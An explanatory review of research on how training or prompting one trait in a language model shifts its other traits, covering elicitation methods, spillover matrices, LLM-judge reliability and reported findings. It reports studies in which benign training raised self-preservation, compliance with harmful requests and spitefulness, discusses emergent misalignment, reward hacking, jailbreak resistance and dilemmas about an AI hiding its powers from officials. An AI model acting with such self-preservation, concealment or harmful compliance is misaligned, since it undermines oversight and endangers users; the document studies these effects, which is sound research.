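# How training or prompting one trait in a language model changes its other traits

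## Traits, ways of inducing them, and what spillover means

Hunter, Terry and colleagues found in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) that further training (fine-tuning) on examples of cooperation made language models more willing to help with harmful requests. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers often want to change one trait, for example to make a model warmer or more cautious with money. Other traits also shift when they do this, sometimes in ways nobody chose. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to study these side effects by strengthening one trait at a time and measuring many others.

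In this field, a trait (also called a disposition or propensity) is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour. A model counts as sycophantic if its answers to many different questions lean towards flattery and agreement, whether or not it has an inner life. A trait need not be part of personality in the everyday sense. The 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues study include agreeableness and narcissism, but also claiming to be sentient and weighing probabilities against payoffs.

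The target trait is the one an experimenter sets out to raise or lower, and elicitation is any method of doing so. The on-target effect is how much the target trait changes. Spillover is a change in a trait the experimenter did not target, and S(A→B) stands for the effect on trait B of eliciting trait A. Spillover differs from ordinary generalisation, in which the same trait carries over to new situations. For example, if training on cautious financial advice also makes a model cautious about medicine, its caution has generalised, whereas starting to flatter its users would be spillover. The distinction can be unclear when two traits are closely related. Hunter and colleagues count a change in self-preservation after eliciting power-seeking as spillover, although such a change is to be expected.

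### How experimenters induce a trait

A model acquires its behaviour in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, it learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations continue. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, answers in two sentences and stops. Several of the methods below are small versions of post-training.

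The easiest way to induce a trait is to ask for it in a system prompt, a block of text placed before the conversation with instructions for how the model should behave throughout. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it affects only conversations that include it.

In-context examples also go in the prompt, but they show the trait instead of describing it. The experimenter includes sample questions with answers that display the trait (Hunter and colleagues used eight), and the model answers new questions in the same way. This works even on a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early prompt of fourteen helpful conversations that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant.

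Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights. The experimenter collects answers that show the trait, and training raises the probability the model gives to each successive word or piece of a word in them. Hunter and colleagues used fifty such answers per trait and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. Training an adapter takes little enough compute that a team can make one for each of two dozen traits, all starting from the same model.

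Preference training uses two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, SFT trains a model to imitate one given text token by token, whereas preference training compares whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on these pairs without a separate model to score answers.

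In reinforcement learning, the experimenter supplies only a score for each answer the model writes, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The size of the update depends on how far the score is from a baseline, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book. In GRPO, the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 40, 60, 70 and 90, the average is 65, so training makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely, with a stronger push toward the answer that scored 90 than the one that scored 70. Hunter and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and used an LLM judge, a second language model, to score how strongly each answer showed the target trait. The model therefore learns from text it wrote itself, whereas in SFT it learns from text written by whoever made the examples.

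Steering touches neither the prompt nor the weights. It acts on activations, the numbers that pass through the network while the model writes. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, sets out one recipe. The experimenter has the model answer questions under a system prompt that brings out the trait, then under one that suppresses it, and records the activations at one layer of the network both times. Subtracting the averages gives a steering vector:

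v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The experimenter then replaces the activation h with h + αv each time the model generates a token. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

### Reading a spillover matrix

A spillover matrix has one row for each elicited trait and one column for each measured trait. Each number below is the change in the column's trait, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, after someone raises the row's trait. The numbers are invented.

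| Trait raised | Change in warmth | Change in sycophancy | Change in risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +30 | +12 | −1 |
| Sycophancy | +3 | +35 | +8 |
| Risk-taking | −6 | +7 | +25 |

Each row is one experiment. Raising warmth by 30 points also raised sycophancy by 12 and barely changed risk-taking. The diagonal, from +30 down to +25, shows the on-target effects, and the other six cells show spillover. Each column shows how one trait changed across the experiments. Sycophancy rose in all three, even the one targeting risk-taking, so the training procedure itself may make the model more sycophantic whatever the target. Drift is the part of a shift that appears whichever trait the experimenter targets.

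Suppose somebody had instead scored a hundred existing chatbots and found that the warmer ones flatter more. That correlation is the same whichever trait comes first, so it can't show whether training for warmth produces flattery, training for flattery produces warmth, or a third source, such as training on users' ratings, produces both. The matrix has a separate cell for each direction. Here S(warmth→sycophancy) is +12 and S(sycophancy→warmth) is only +3, so a developer who makes a chatbot warmer should expect more flattery, while a tester who deliberately builds a flattering model should expect little added warmth. The matrix covers only interventions that increase a trait. Lowering sycophancy might affect warmth quite differently, and measuring that effect would require a separate row.

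Each cell S(A→B) measures how B changes when someone tries to raise A by a particular method. The method may change more than A. Fifty answers picked for their warmth will probably also be informal, and perhaps a little too agreeable, and the model learns from all of that. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their data never elicit one trait on its own. The measurement is what a developer needs, but it does not prove that A itself causes B inside the model.

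Research on model personality has often measured only the trait it set out to change. The steering experiments in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) raised or lowered one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) at a time. The paper predicts that tuning one trait will affect certain others, but leaves measuring those effects to later work.

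### Character training

The missing cells matter most to the companies that do character training, which is post-training meant to give a model a chosen personality or set of values. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) is an early public account of this training, as applied to the Claude 3 models. Staff wrote a list of traits in the first person. Claude then generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several answers to each message while shown the traits, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores answers. People gave no feedback on individual answers, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, which amounts to inspecting the rows of the matrix by hand.

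Anthropic now uses a constitution, a written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have. It is 20,000 words long and is used in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training first on documents about the constitution, then SFT on answers that accord with it, then reinforcement learning in varied settings. Developers worry about spillover, but they also rely on it. One reason Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues give for the documents is that once a model has learned the character in detail, fine-tuning it on only some of the characteristics should be enough for the rest to follow.

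*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) was the first open implementation of character training. It covered eleven personas, including humorous, loving and malevolent ones, each defined by a constitution of about ten first-person statements. For preference training, a teacher model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the chosen answers, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without the constitution. The resulting model then wrote reflections on its own character and conversations with a copy of itself, which were used for supervised fine-tuning. The constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour, but the trained models also became less likely to express the opposite traits. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns the constitution's broader intent as well as its specific statements.

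Other side effects are less welcome. Some safety researchers would like AI agents to be risk-averse about money and other resources, because a misaligned but risk-averse agent should prefer a modest, reliable payment from humans to a small chance of seizing far more. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions describing this risk aversion and trained four models on them. All four also came to prefer smaller rewards now over larger ones later, a trait labelled myopic reward in the evaluation. Power-seeking changed only modestly, survival instinct rose in some models and fell in others, and the desire for wealth hardly changed. The study compared the models with themselves before training, so part of the myopia could be general drift from training rather than an effect of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues consider side effects worth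 checking because a rise in power-seeking might outweigh the benefit of making deals with humans more likely.

Little of this is public. When OpenAI made GPT-4o noticeably more cheerful in February 2025, the effects went almost entirely undocumented, according to *Character training*, an Interconnects newsletter essay on the update. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the company's own shaping of traits as "more of an art than a science". Lambert writes that the core trade-offs of character training were still unknown as of 2026.

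### Where spillover might come from

Drift aside, there are four candidate reasons why moving one trait should move another in particular.

- Overlap of meaning: an answer cannot become crueller and stay as kind as it was, so some spillover follows from what the words mean.
- Human personality: traits vary together in people (those who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism), and a model that learned from human writing may have taken on the same structure.
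- Human beliefs about personality: people expect certain traits to go together, for instance that a generous person will also be honest, and a model could reproduce the expectation whether or not it is true.
- Co-occurrence in text: if two traits often appear in the same documents or the same characters, training on one may call up the other.

Marks and colleagues offer a mechanism for the last of these. Predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. For example, they gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and in the model's continuation David wrote a lukewarm reference. On their account, a model learns many such characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character is speaking. Because a person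 who does one thing is more likely to do certain others, training on one behaviour also changes the model's other behaviours. They apply this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to broadly bad behaviour.

People's beliefs about which traits go together are hard to separate from patterns in text, because people write their beliefs down. A novelist who thinks gamblers are charming writes charming gamblers, and a model trained on the novel can learn that pattern. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) assumes that Claude will draw on human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training. Asking people which traits go together will therefore often give much the same list as counting which traits occur together in a large body of text. If spillover matches that list, the match alone doesn't show whether people's beliefs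 or the patterns in text produced it. To separate the two, an experimenter would need pairs of traits on which the text and people's stated beliefs disagree, or a model whose training text they control. Real human personality is a little easier to isolate, because people are sometimes wrong about which traits go together, and in those cases a model that learned from their writing should repeat the mistake.

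## How spillover between traits is measured

Choosing between these explanations requires a matrix of real measurements. Hunter and colleagues produced ten such matrices, one for each combination of model and elicitation method they tried.

### From a trait to a judge's score

They first wrote a test for each of their 24 traits. Some traits have narrower meanings than their names suggest. Certainty is how confidently a model defends a position relative to the evidence for it, and procedural fidelity is insistence on established procedure even where an exception seems justified. A model scores high on harm refusal when it complies with a user who wants to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

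The questions for each trait were generated automatically from a set of starting scenarios. Each question has two reference answers, one showing the trait strongly and one showing it weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of these answers. Fifty questions per trait were used for elicitation and at least 100 others for testing, for a total of 3,683 test questions.

They then elicited each trait in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small post-trained model run with its step-by-step reasoning switched off; Qwen3.5-9B-Base, its base model; and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger model from a different family. They used four methods (system prompts, in-context examples, SFT and GRPO), but didn't use system prompts on the base model or in-context examples on Nemotron. With 24 traits for each of the ten combinations of model and method, there were 240 runs.

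After each run, the model answered the test questions for all 24 traits, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers in two stages. The judge first rated how much evidence each answer gave about the trait, from 0 to 100, and answers rated below 50 were excluded. It then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 100 on the trait itself. The first stage prevents uninformative answers from being counted as low scores. For example, if a question about investing savings is meant to reveal risk-taking and the model replies by defining an index fund, a score of 0 would wrongly record the model as cautious.

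Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait had barely changed (by less than 0.2 in the units explained below). If training for agreeableness doesn't change agreeableness, any other changes can't be effects of becoming more agreeable. SFT failed to raise neuroticism in any of the three models. It also failed to raise agreeableness, caring about the user and caring about animals in both post-trained models, so the SFT results for those three traits come only from the base model.

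### From judge scores to S(A→B)

Spillover is the difference between two standardised scores for trait B:

S(A→B) = z(B after eliciting A) − z(B before)

z(B) = [mean of logit((s + 0.5) / 101) over B's test questions] / σ

Here s is the judge's score for one answer and logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)). Adding 0.5 to s and dividing by 101 keeps q strictly between 0 and 1, because the logit is infinite at 0 and 1.

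The logit stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 58 adds 0.32 to the logit, while a rise from 90 to 98 adds 1.52. On the raw scale, a model that already scored 90 could rise by only ten more points, so even a large increase in the trait would look small.

The divisor σ is the standard deviation of trait B's logits across individual answers from the original model and all the versions of it that one method produced. Dividing by σ makes shifts comparable across traits whose scores vary by different amounts. An S of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation.

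For an invented example, suppose someone raises warmth and measures sycophancy with only three questions, and σ is 1.5.

| Question | Score before | Logit before | Score after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2.15 | 20 | −1.37 |
| 2 | 20 | −1.37 | 30 | −0.84 |
| 3 | 40 | −0.40 | 60 | +0.40 |
| Mean | | −1.31 | | −0.60 |

The mean logit rises by 0.71, and dividing by 1.5 gives S(warmth→sycophancy) = +0.47.

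The transform also magnifies small inconsistencies in judging. On a single answer, the gap between scores of 0 and 3 counts as much as the gap between 27 and 73. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats LLM judges' scores as too unreliable for such fine distinctions and uses its judge only to sort answers into three groups. Each trait, model and method also has its own σ, so the units differ slightly between them, which complicates any comparison of S(A→B) with S(B→A).

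### Questions that test two traits at once

A sycophancy question might describe a user who plans to put all their savings into one stock. A sycophantic answer praises the plan and so also endorses a gamble, which means a model trained on such answers learns both sycophancy and gambling. A model trained only to gamble will also praise the plan, and the judge will score it as sycophantic. Both matrix cells for this pair of traits then show spillover that comes from the content of the question, so the matrix partly reflects how the test questions were written.

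Hunter and colleagues tried to remove such questions in five stages:

1. They checked that the judge gives no score to answers that plainly have nothing to do with the trait.
2. They scored every reference answer on all the other traits as well as its own.
3. They removed questions whose reference answers also differed markedly on more than one unintended trait.
4. A language model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the rewrite with the least overlap.
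5. They generated fresh questions, modelled on the surviving ones, until each test was back to full size.

In the example, a rewrite might have the user show off a poem, where praise puts nobody's savings at risk.

The filter could be stricter. The rule in stage 3 can let through a question that mixes only sycophancy and risk-taking, and one overlap is enough to distort a cell. Filtering also can't remove the cues about other traits that even a well-chosen answer carries, so Hunter and colleagues can't say how much of the spillover comes from the model and how much from the text they trained it on.

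### EigenBench: models judging one another

A rubric fixes one reading of a trait in advance, but people may disagree about whether an answer is kind or fawning, as Chang, Piff and colleagues point out in *EigenBench* (2025). Their method, also called EigenBench, has a group of models judge each other against a constitution. Two models answer the same scenario without access to the criteria. A third model, given the constitution but not the names of the other two, comments on each answer separately and then picks the better one or declares a tie.

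The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and the result counts as a tie if its choice changes. This precaution matters because Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40% of pairs when it judged without writing separate comments, and still did so in 26% when it wrote them.

A Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a standard statistical model for contests that can end in ties, then turns the verdicts into strengths. If s_ij is the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i, then

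P(i prefers j to k) = s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i √(s_ij s_ik))

where λ_i is judge i's readiness to declare ties. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a λ of 1, the stronger model wins four comparisons in seven, loses one and ties two. Because each judge has its own set of strengths, two judges can read the same constitution differently.

The strengths give T_ij, the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the whole group. The final score weights each judge by that judge's own score:

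t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

This looks circular, but it has exactly one solution once the scores must add up to 1. Chang and colleagues describe it as a rotating judgeship. Each judge hands over to the model that answered best in its opinion, and t_j is the share of time that model j spends as judge. A last formula converts the shares into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j)

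With N models in the group, an average share gives 1500 and twice the average gives about 1620.

*Side Effects of Character Training* uses the method to measure spillover. It takes the adapters that Maiya and colleagues released for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on one of 11 constitutions, and rates them all on every constitution using 200 moral dilemmas. Each cell in the resulting table is the trained model's Elo rating minus the untrained model's. The columns show which constitution a model was trained on and the rows show which one it was rated on, the reverse of Hunter and colleagues' layout.

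S measures how a model differs from its earlier version on a fixed rubric, whereas an Elo rating ranks it within a particular group and changes when the group does. For example, Grok 4's rating for kindness fell from 1501 to 1478 when Chang and colleagues added two Claude models. The trained models also serve as judges, so training one to be sarcastic also changes one of the judges of sarcasm. Judges are weighted on the assumption that models which fit a constitution well are good judges of it. That is plausible for kindness, but *Side Effects of Character Training* doubts it for a constitution describing misalignment, where the highest scorers may be the worst judges. To guard against this, the study adds three commercial models to the group.

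EigenBench does not depend on one judge's judgment. When Chang and colleagues asked seven people to rate the same models for kindness, the people's ratings differed from the LLM judges' ratings about as much as they differed from each other.

### Why not ask the model?

A model's answers about its own traits are a poor guide to its behavior. This limits the value of personality questionnaires, even though giving a model questions about its own caution before and after training would take far less effort than either method.

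Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five, then gave them tasks from psychology. One was a card game in which turning over more cards means taking more risk. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When Han and colleagues prompted the models to be agreeable, the questionnaire score for agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy barely changed (0.03). A spillover matrix built from questionnaires could therefore record a personality change that doesn't appear in the model's behaviour.

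The Big Five may be too broad to predict specific behaviours, since even in people these traits rarely correlate with one above 0.2. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward particular behaviours. Stated intentions correlated with sycophancy at 0.47 when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate ones. This suggests that the models' earlier answers had shaped their behaviour when both were in the same conversation. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so self-reports can still help predict behaviour for some traits.

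Models' self-reports still differ from their behaviour when the questions are written for language models instead of people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested such questions, mainly by comparing the answers with human ratings of the models' behaviour. Self-ratings also differ from EigenBench rankings. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but ranked sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks but ranked third.

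Answers to test questions are closer to behaviour than self-descriptions are, but they are still only text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a case in which safety training on chat prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests while it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Neither matrix includes agent tasks.

### How far to trust the judge

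All the scores in the 24-trait study come from one judge. As a check, Hunter and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 re-score 1,200 answers, 50 per trait. The two judges' rankings correlated at ρ = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Within single traits, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. The single-trait figures are a better test of agreement, because two judges can reach a high overall correlation just by agreeing that the models are more caring than spiteful.

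Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), predictors given only the surface form of answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Judges that react to the same surface features will agree for that reason alone. Human ratings are a better check. For *PERSONA* (2026), three experts rated 200 answers for Big Five traits, and their ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.91 on average. Hunter and colleagues made only spot-checks against human raters. Human ratings matter most for their GRPO runs, because the same judge supplied the reward during training, and a model can learn to get high scores from a judge without acquiring the trait.

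The halo effect, in which a rater who likes one quality of an answer scores the others more favorably, is the most troublesome bias for measuring spillover. If a judge finds an answer warm and therefore scores it as less narcissistic, the matrix will show warmth reducing narcissism. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that LLM judges tend to give similar scores across criteria even when an answer is weaker on some of them, and that scoring each criterion separately reduces the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate scoring for the same reason. Hunter and colleagues also use a separate rubric for each trait, although the judge still reads the whole answer every time.

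Nobody has measured how much halo remains in their scores, and estimates from other settings don't transfer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, estimated the halo of the same human raters at 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter little when the aim is to detect change, because biases that are the same before and after cancel out. This is true of a judge who is always too harsh, but not of the halo effect, because raising a model's warmth also changes the judge's opinion of its other traits.

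### How much of a shift is noise

Models can give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so some apparent spillover would turn up even if nothing had changed. To measure this variation, Kaplan put the same questions to each of 40 model versions twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access than its task needs, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. Running the same model on a different server could also shift the result by up to 3 points.

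The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than using a better judge does, but halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for a model that almost always answered acceptably, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more.

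Hunter and colleagues give no margin of error for individual cells, but it can be estimated roughly. S is measured in standard deviations of single answers, so an average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.14. Kaplan counts a shift as reliably detectable at 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.4 here. Asking the same questions before and after narrows this margin somewhat, but the 0.2 threshold for a successful run is still well below it, so a few runs may have passed by luck.

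This estimate leaves out the randomness of training. Each of the 240 runs used a single random seed, and another seed could have produced a somewhat different model. Kaplan repeated a few training runs with a new seed, and the behavioural results agreed within their margins of error. The bootstrap errors in *Side Effects of Character Training* also exclude this randomness, since they come from resampling the verdicts on a single adapter per constitution.

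The 216 successful runs yield almost 5,000 measurements of spillover, and at the usual 5% level about 250 would look significant even if no trait had influenced any other. A shift that recurs in all three models is therefore much more credible than a striking value in a single measurement.

Test settings can affect results more than any of this noise. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave acceptable answers about self-interest 30 percentage points less often than the copy. With reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point. Hunter and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off, so their matrix may show larger side effects than people would see with reasoning on.

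## What training one trait does to the others

### How large the side effects are

Training for one trait usually changes that trait much more than it changes the others. For each successful run, Hunter and colleagues compared the shift in the target trait with the average size of the shifts, in either direction, in the other 23. The median ratio was 0.27, so in a typical run the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target. If training raises cooperation by 2 standard deviations, the other traits should shift by about half a standard deviation on average. The comparison covers the 216 runs that raised a trait and 21 that used SFT to lower one. In all but three of these 237 runs, the average side effect was smaller than the shift in the target trait.

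Side effects also grow with the on-target effect (rank correlation 0.45), so a developer who wants a stronger trait should expect larger changes in other traits. Both patterns held for every elicitation method and for base and post-trained models, with ratios between 0.20 and 0.31. Some of that quarter is noise, because with a standard error of about 0.14 per cell, even an unchanged model would show an average absolute shift of about 0.1.

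Some individual effects are also much larger than the average. SFT on certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations across the three models. This may be because a model that defends its positions more firmly also contradicts its users more.

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, also found that the trained trait changes most. They trained ten LoRA adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits, using a version of the character training that Maiya and colleagues developed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they ran their full set of tests, every adapter changed its own trait more than the other four, but none left the other four unchanged, even though each adapter's constitution stated that the model does not vary on them.

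Baines and colleagues made the traits less entangled by having the teacher model write both the chosen and rejected answers. In the original recipe, the answers come from different models, so they differ in every way the two models' writing does. When the teacher wrote both, the pairs differed mainly in the trait itself.

### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

A small average shift can still be a problem if the traits that move are dangerous. Hunter and colleagues looked for benign training that raised any of seven malevolent traits: spitefulness, power-seeking, resource acquisition, narcissism, self-preservation, punitiveness and compliance with harmful requests. The last trait is misleadingly named "harm-refusal", but a high score means compliance. They counted training as benign if it didn't aim to raise a malevolent trait, sycophancy or claims of superintelligence, or to lower a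 prosocial trait.

These are the strongest effects they report for SFT, averaged over the three models. Each was positive in all three.

| Trait raised | Malevolent trait that rose | Change (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk-taking | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
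| Deontological ethics (judging acts by rules and duties) | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics (judging acts by the character they express) | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training a model to be spiteful raised its compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and its punitiveness by 0.65. Cooperation training had about 70% of that effect on harmful compliance and nearly the same effect on punitiveness.

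All six shifts are larger than about 0.4, the threshold for telling a single cell's shift from noise, and they agree across three models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are probably somewhat inflated, because Hunter and colleagues picked the largest effects from dozens of candidate pairs. The scores also compare each model with itself before training, so they include any drift.

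The link between sentience and self-preservation is the easiest to understand, because a character that claims to have experiences has something to lose if it is switched off. Benign training also raised self-preservation more often than any other malevolent trait.

The effects of training for cooperation are harder to explain. The training lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, which doesn't fit the idea that the model simply became more willing to go along with whatever the user wants, including harm to somebody else.

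The fall in agreeableness may be a better clue. When Baines and colleagues lowered agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model complied with more harmful requests. When they raised it, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) worked less often. The opposite result could easily have been true, because their definition of agreeableness includes compliance and trust as well as altruism. In both studies, models that became less agreeable also became more willing to help with harm. Neither study shows that the loss of agreeableness caused the extra compliance. The training could have caused both changes by weakening something that earlier post-training had put in place.

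### Sarcasm and misalignment

Training a model on one trait can increase a harmful tendency more than training for that tendency does. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, the model trained on a sarcasm constitution gained 140 Elo points on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained on misalignment gained only 115. Under the Elo formula used in EigenBench, a gain of 140 means the sarcastic model's share of the judges' trust was 2.2 times the untrained model's. Training on misalignment also increased sarcasm, but by only 52 points.

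The misalignment constitution describes a model that seems friendly but takes quiet pleasure in causing harm and gives plausible but damaging advice. A model that learns this well should write answers that look helpful, so judges may not notice what is wrong with them. Open contempt is easier to spot, which may partly explain why the sarcastic model came out ahead.

Some of the 140 points may also come from judges missing the irony in the sarcastic model's answers. In one sample dilemma, someone offers to help an AI that runs a city's traffic system hide its growing powers from officials. The model replied that nothing says "ethical governance" like hiding such a thing, and asked why anyone should bother telling the officials. The judge read this as a preference for concealment and manipulation, although most people would probably read it as mockery of the plan. In another dilemma, the model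 ridiculed the idea of sabotaging a software update and then told the user to go ahead, and the judge again took the words literally.

Some evidence suggests that the link is more than that. The study also rated three larger Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. None had been trained to be sarcastic, yet all three scored higher than the original model on sarcasm and misalignment, and lower on goodness. This isn't conclusive, because a judge that confuses callousness with sarcasm would produce the same result. Human ratings would help separate the two explanations. The link disappears when the sarcasm constitution is only a system prompt, so it depends on how the model became sarcastic.

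Even training a trait with no apparent moral content can affect safety. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used character training to make the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b prefer particular cheeses and American companies. The three trained versions did less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is marked to get a high score) and gave fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as maths problems. But in a test that gave the model a chance to do harm as an agent, two of them took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore conclude either that the training had made the model safer or that it had made it more dangerous.

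### Why goodness fell

Of the 11 constitutions in *Side Effects of Character Training*, goodness was the easiest to lower. Training on any of the other ten reduced it. Across all 11, training on a constitution raised its own trait by an average of 156 points, but training on goodness raised goodness by only 15. The largest gains were 241 for sycophancy, 226 for humour and 223 for a mathematical style.

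The study's explanation is that the model had little room to improve. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless, so almost any further change was likely to make it worse. If that is right, new training is most likely to damage the traits that a developer has already worked hardest to instil.

Training on the loving constitution lowered the goodness score, and training on the goodness constitution lowered the loving score. The two constitutions partly conflict, even though their names are close in meaning. The goodness constitution favours directness when the truth is harsh and clear disagreement with unethical views, while the loving constitution favours answers that avoid harshness and judgement. A model that learns to soften everything it says will score well on loving and badly on goodness. This is a reason to read the constitutions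 before treating a surprising cell in the matrix as a discovery about the model.

The choice of questions probably made the losses look worse. Many of the study's moral dilemmas involve an AI that could deceive people or exceed its authority. A joking or offhand reply is a poor response to such a dilemma, but the same style might be harmless in a conversation about holiday plans.

The loving model showed side effects early in character training. Preference training raised its loving score and lowered its goodness score. The later stage, in which the model trains on its own reflections, raised the loving score further and changed the other traits again. The 11-by-11 matrix uses adapters from the end of preference training, so the finished models could have somewhat different side effects.

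### Combining adapters

If each adapter has side effects, a developer might try to cancel them with a second adapter. Combining two takes only arithmetic:

new weights = original weights + a × (adapter 1) + b × (adapter 2)

The multipliers a and b set the strength of each trait. A negative multiplier reverses an adapter, so one trained to raise neuroticism can also lower it. Baines and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that combining adapters roughly adds their effects.

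One test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion. Both traits ended up close to where their own adapters would have put them. The changes in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict from the adapters' separate effects, which limits how precisely one adapter can cancel another's side effects.

Raising agreeableness made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter that raises conscientiousness kept most of the resistance with little of the extra refusal. Gemma-3-27B-IT's answers tend to sound frustrated and desperate when a problem has no solution, and using a single adapter to lower neuroticism reduced this.

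With five adapters on the Llama model, scores on a general knowledge test became likely to fall once the adapters' combined strength passed about 2, where 1 is a single adapter at its normal strength.

### A precisely defined preference

Broad traits such as agreeableness cover many behaviours, so it is not surprising that they affect one another. Dhoot and colleagues trained for something much more exact. Their constitutions specify how much an agent should value x dollars:

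u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, although the flip pays $50 on average. It would take a certain $39 over the flip, but it would take the flip over a certain $37. The agent is cautious, but it still takes gambles that are clearly good.

To train in the preference, the researchers had each model answer 960 open-ended prompts about decisions under uncertainty. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, computed how likely it would have been to write each word of those answers, and training made the model more like the copy. The researchers repeated this with twelve versions of the constitution.

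The utility function may explain the largest consistent side effect, the stronger preference for smaller, earlier rewards. The function flattens out so quickly that $500 gives the agent more than 99% of the benefit that any amount of money could. Waiting for $1,000 adds almost nothing, so even a slightly impatient agent would take $500 today. But if the models had learned this, they should also have become less interested in wealth, and their interest in it hardly changed. They may instead have learned a looser idea of caution, in which an immediate reward is safer than a promised one.

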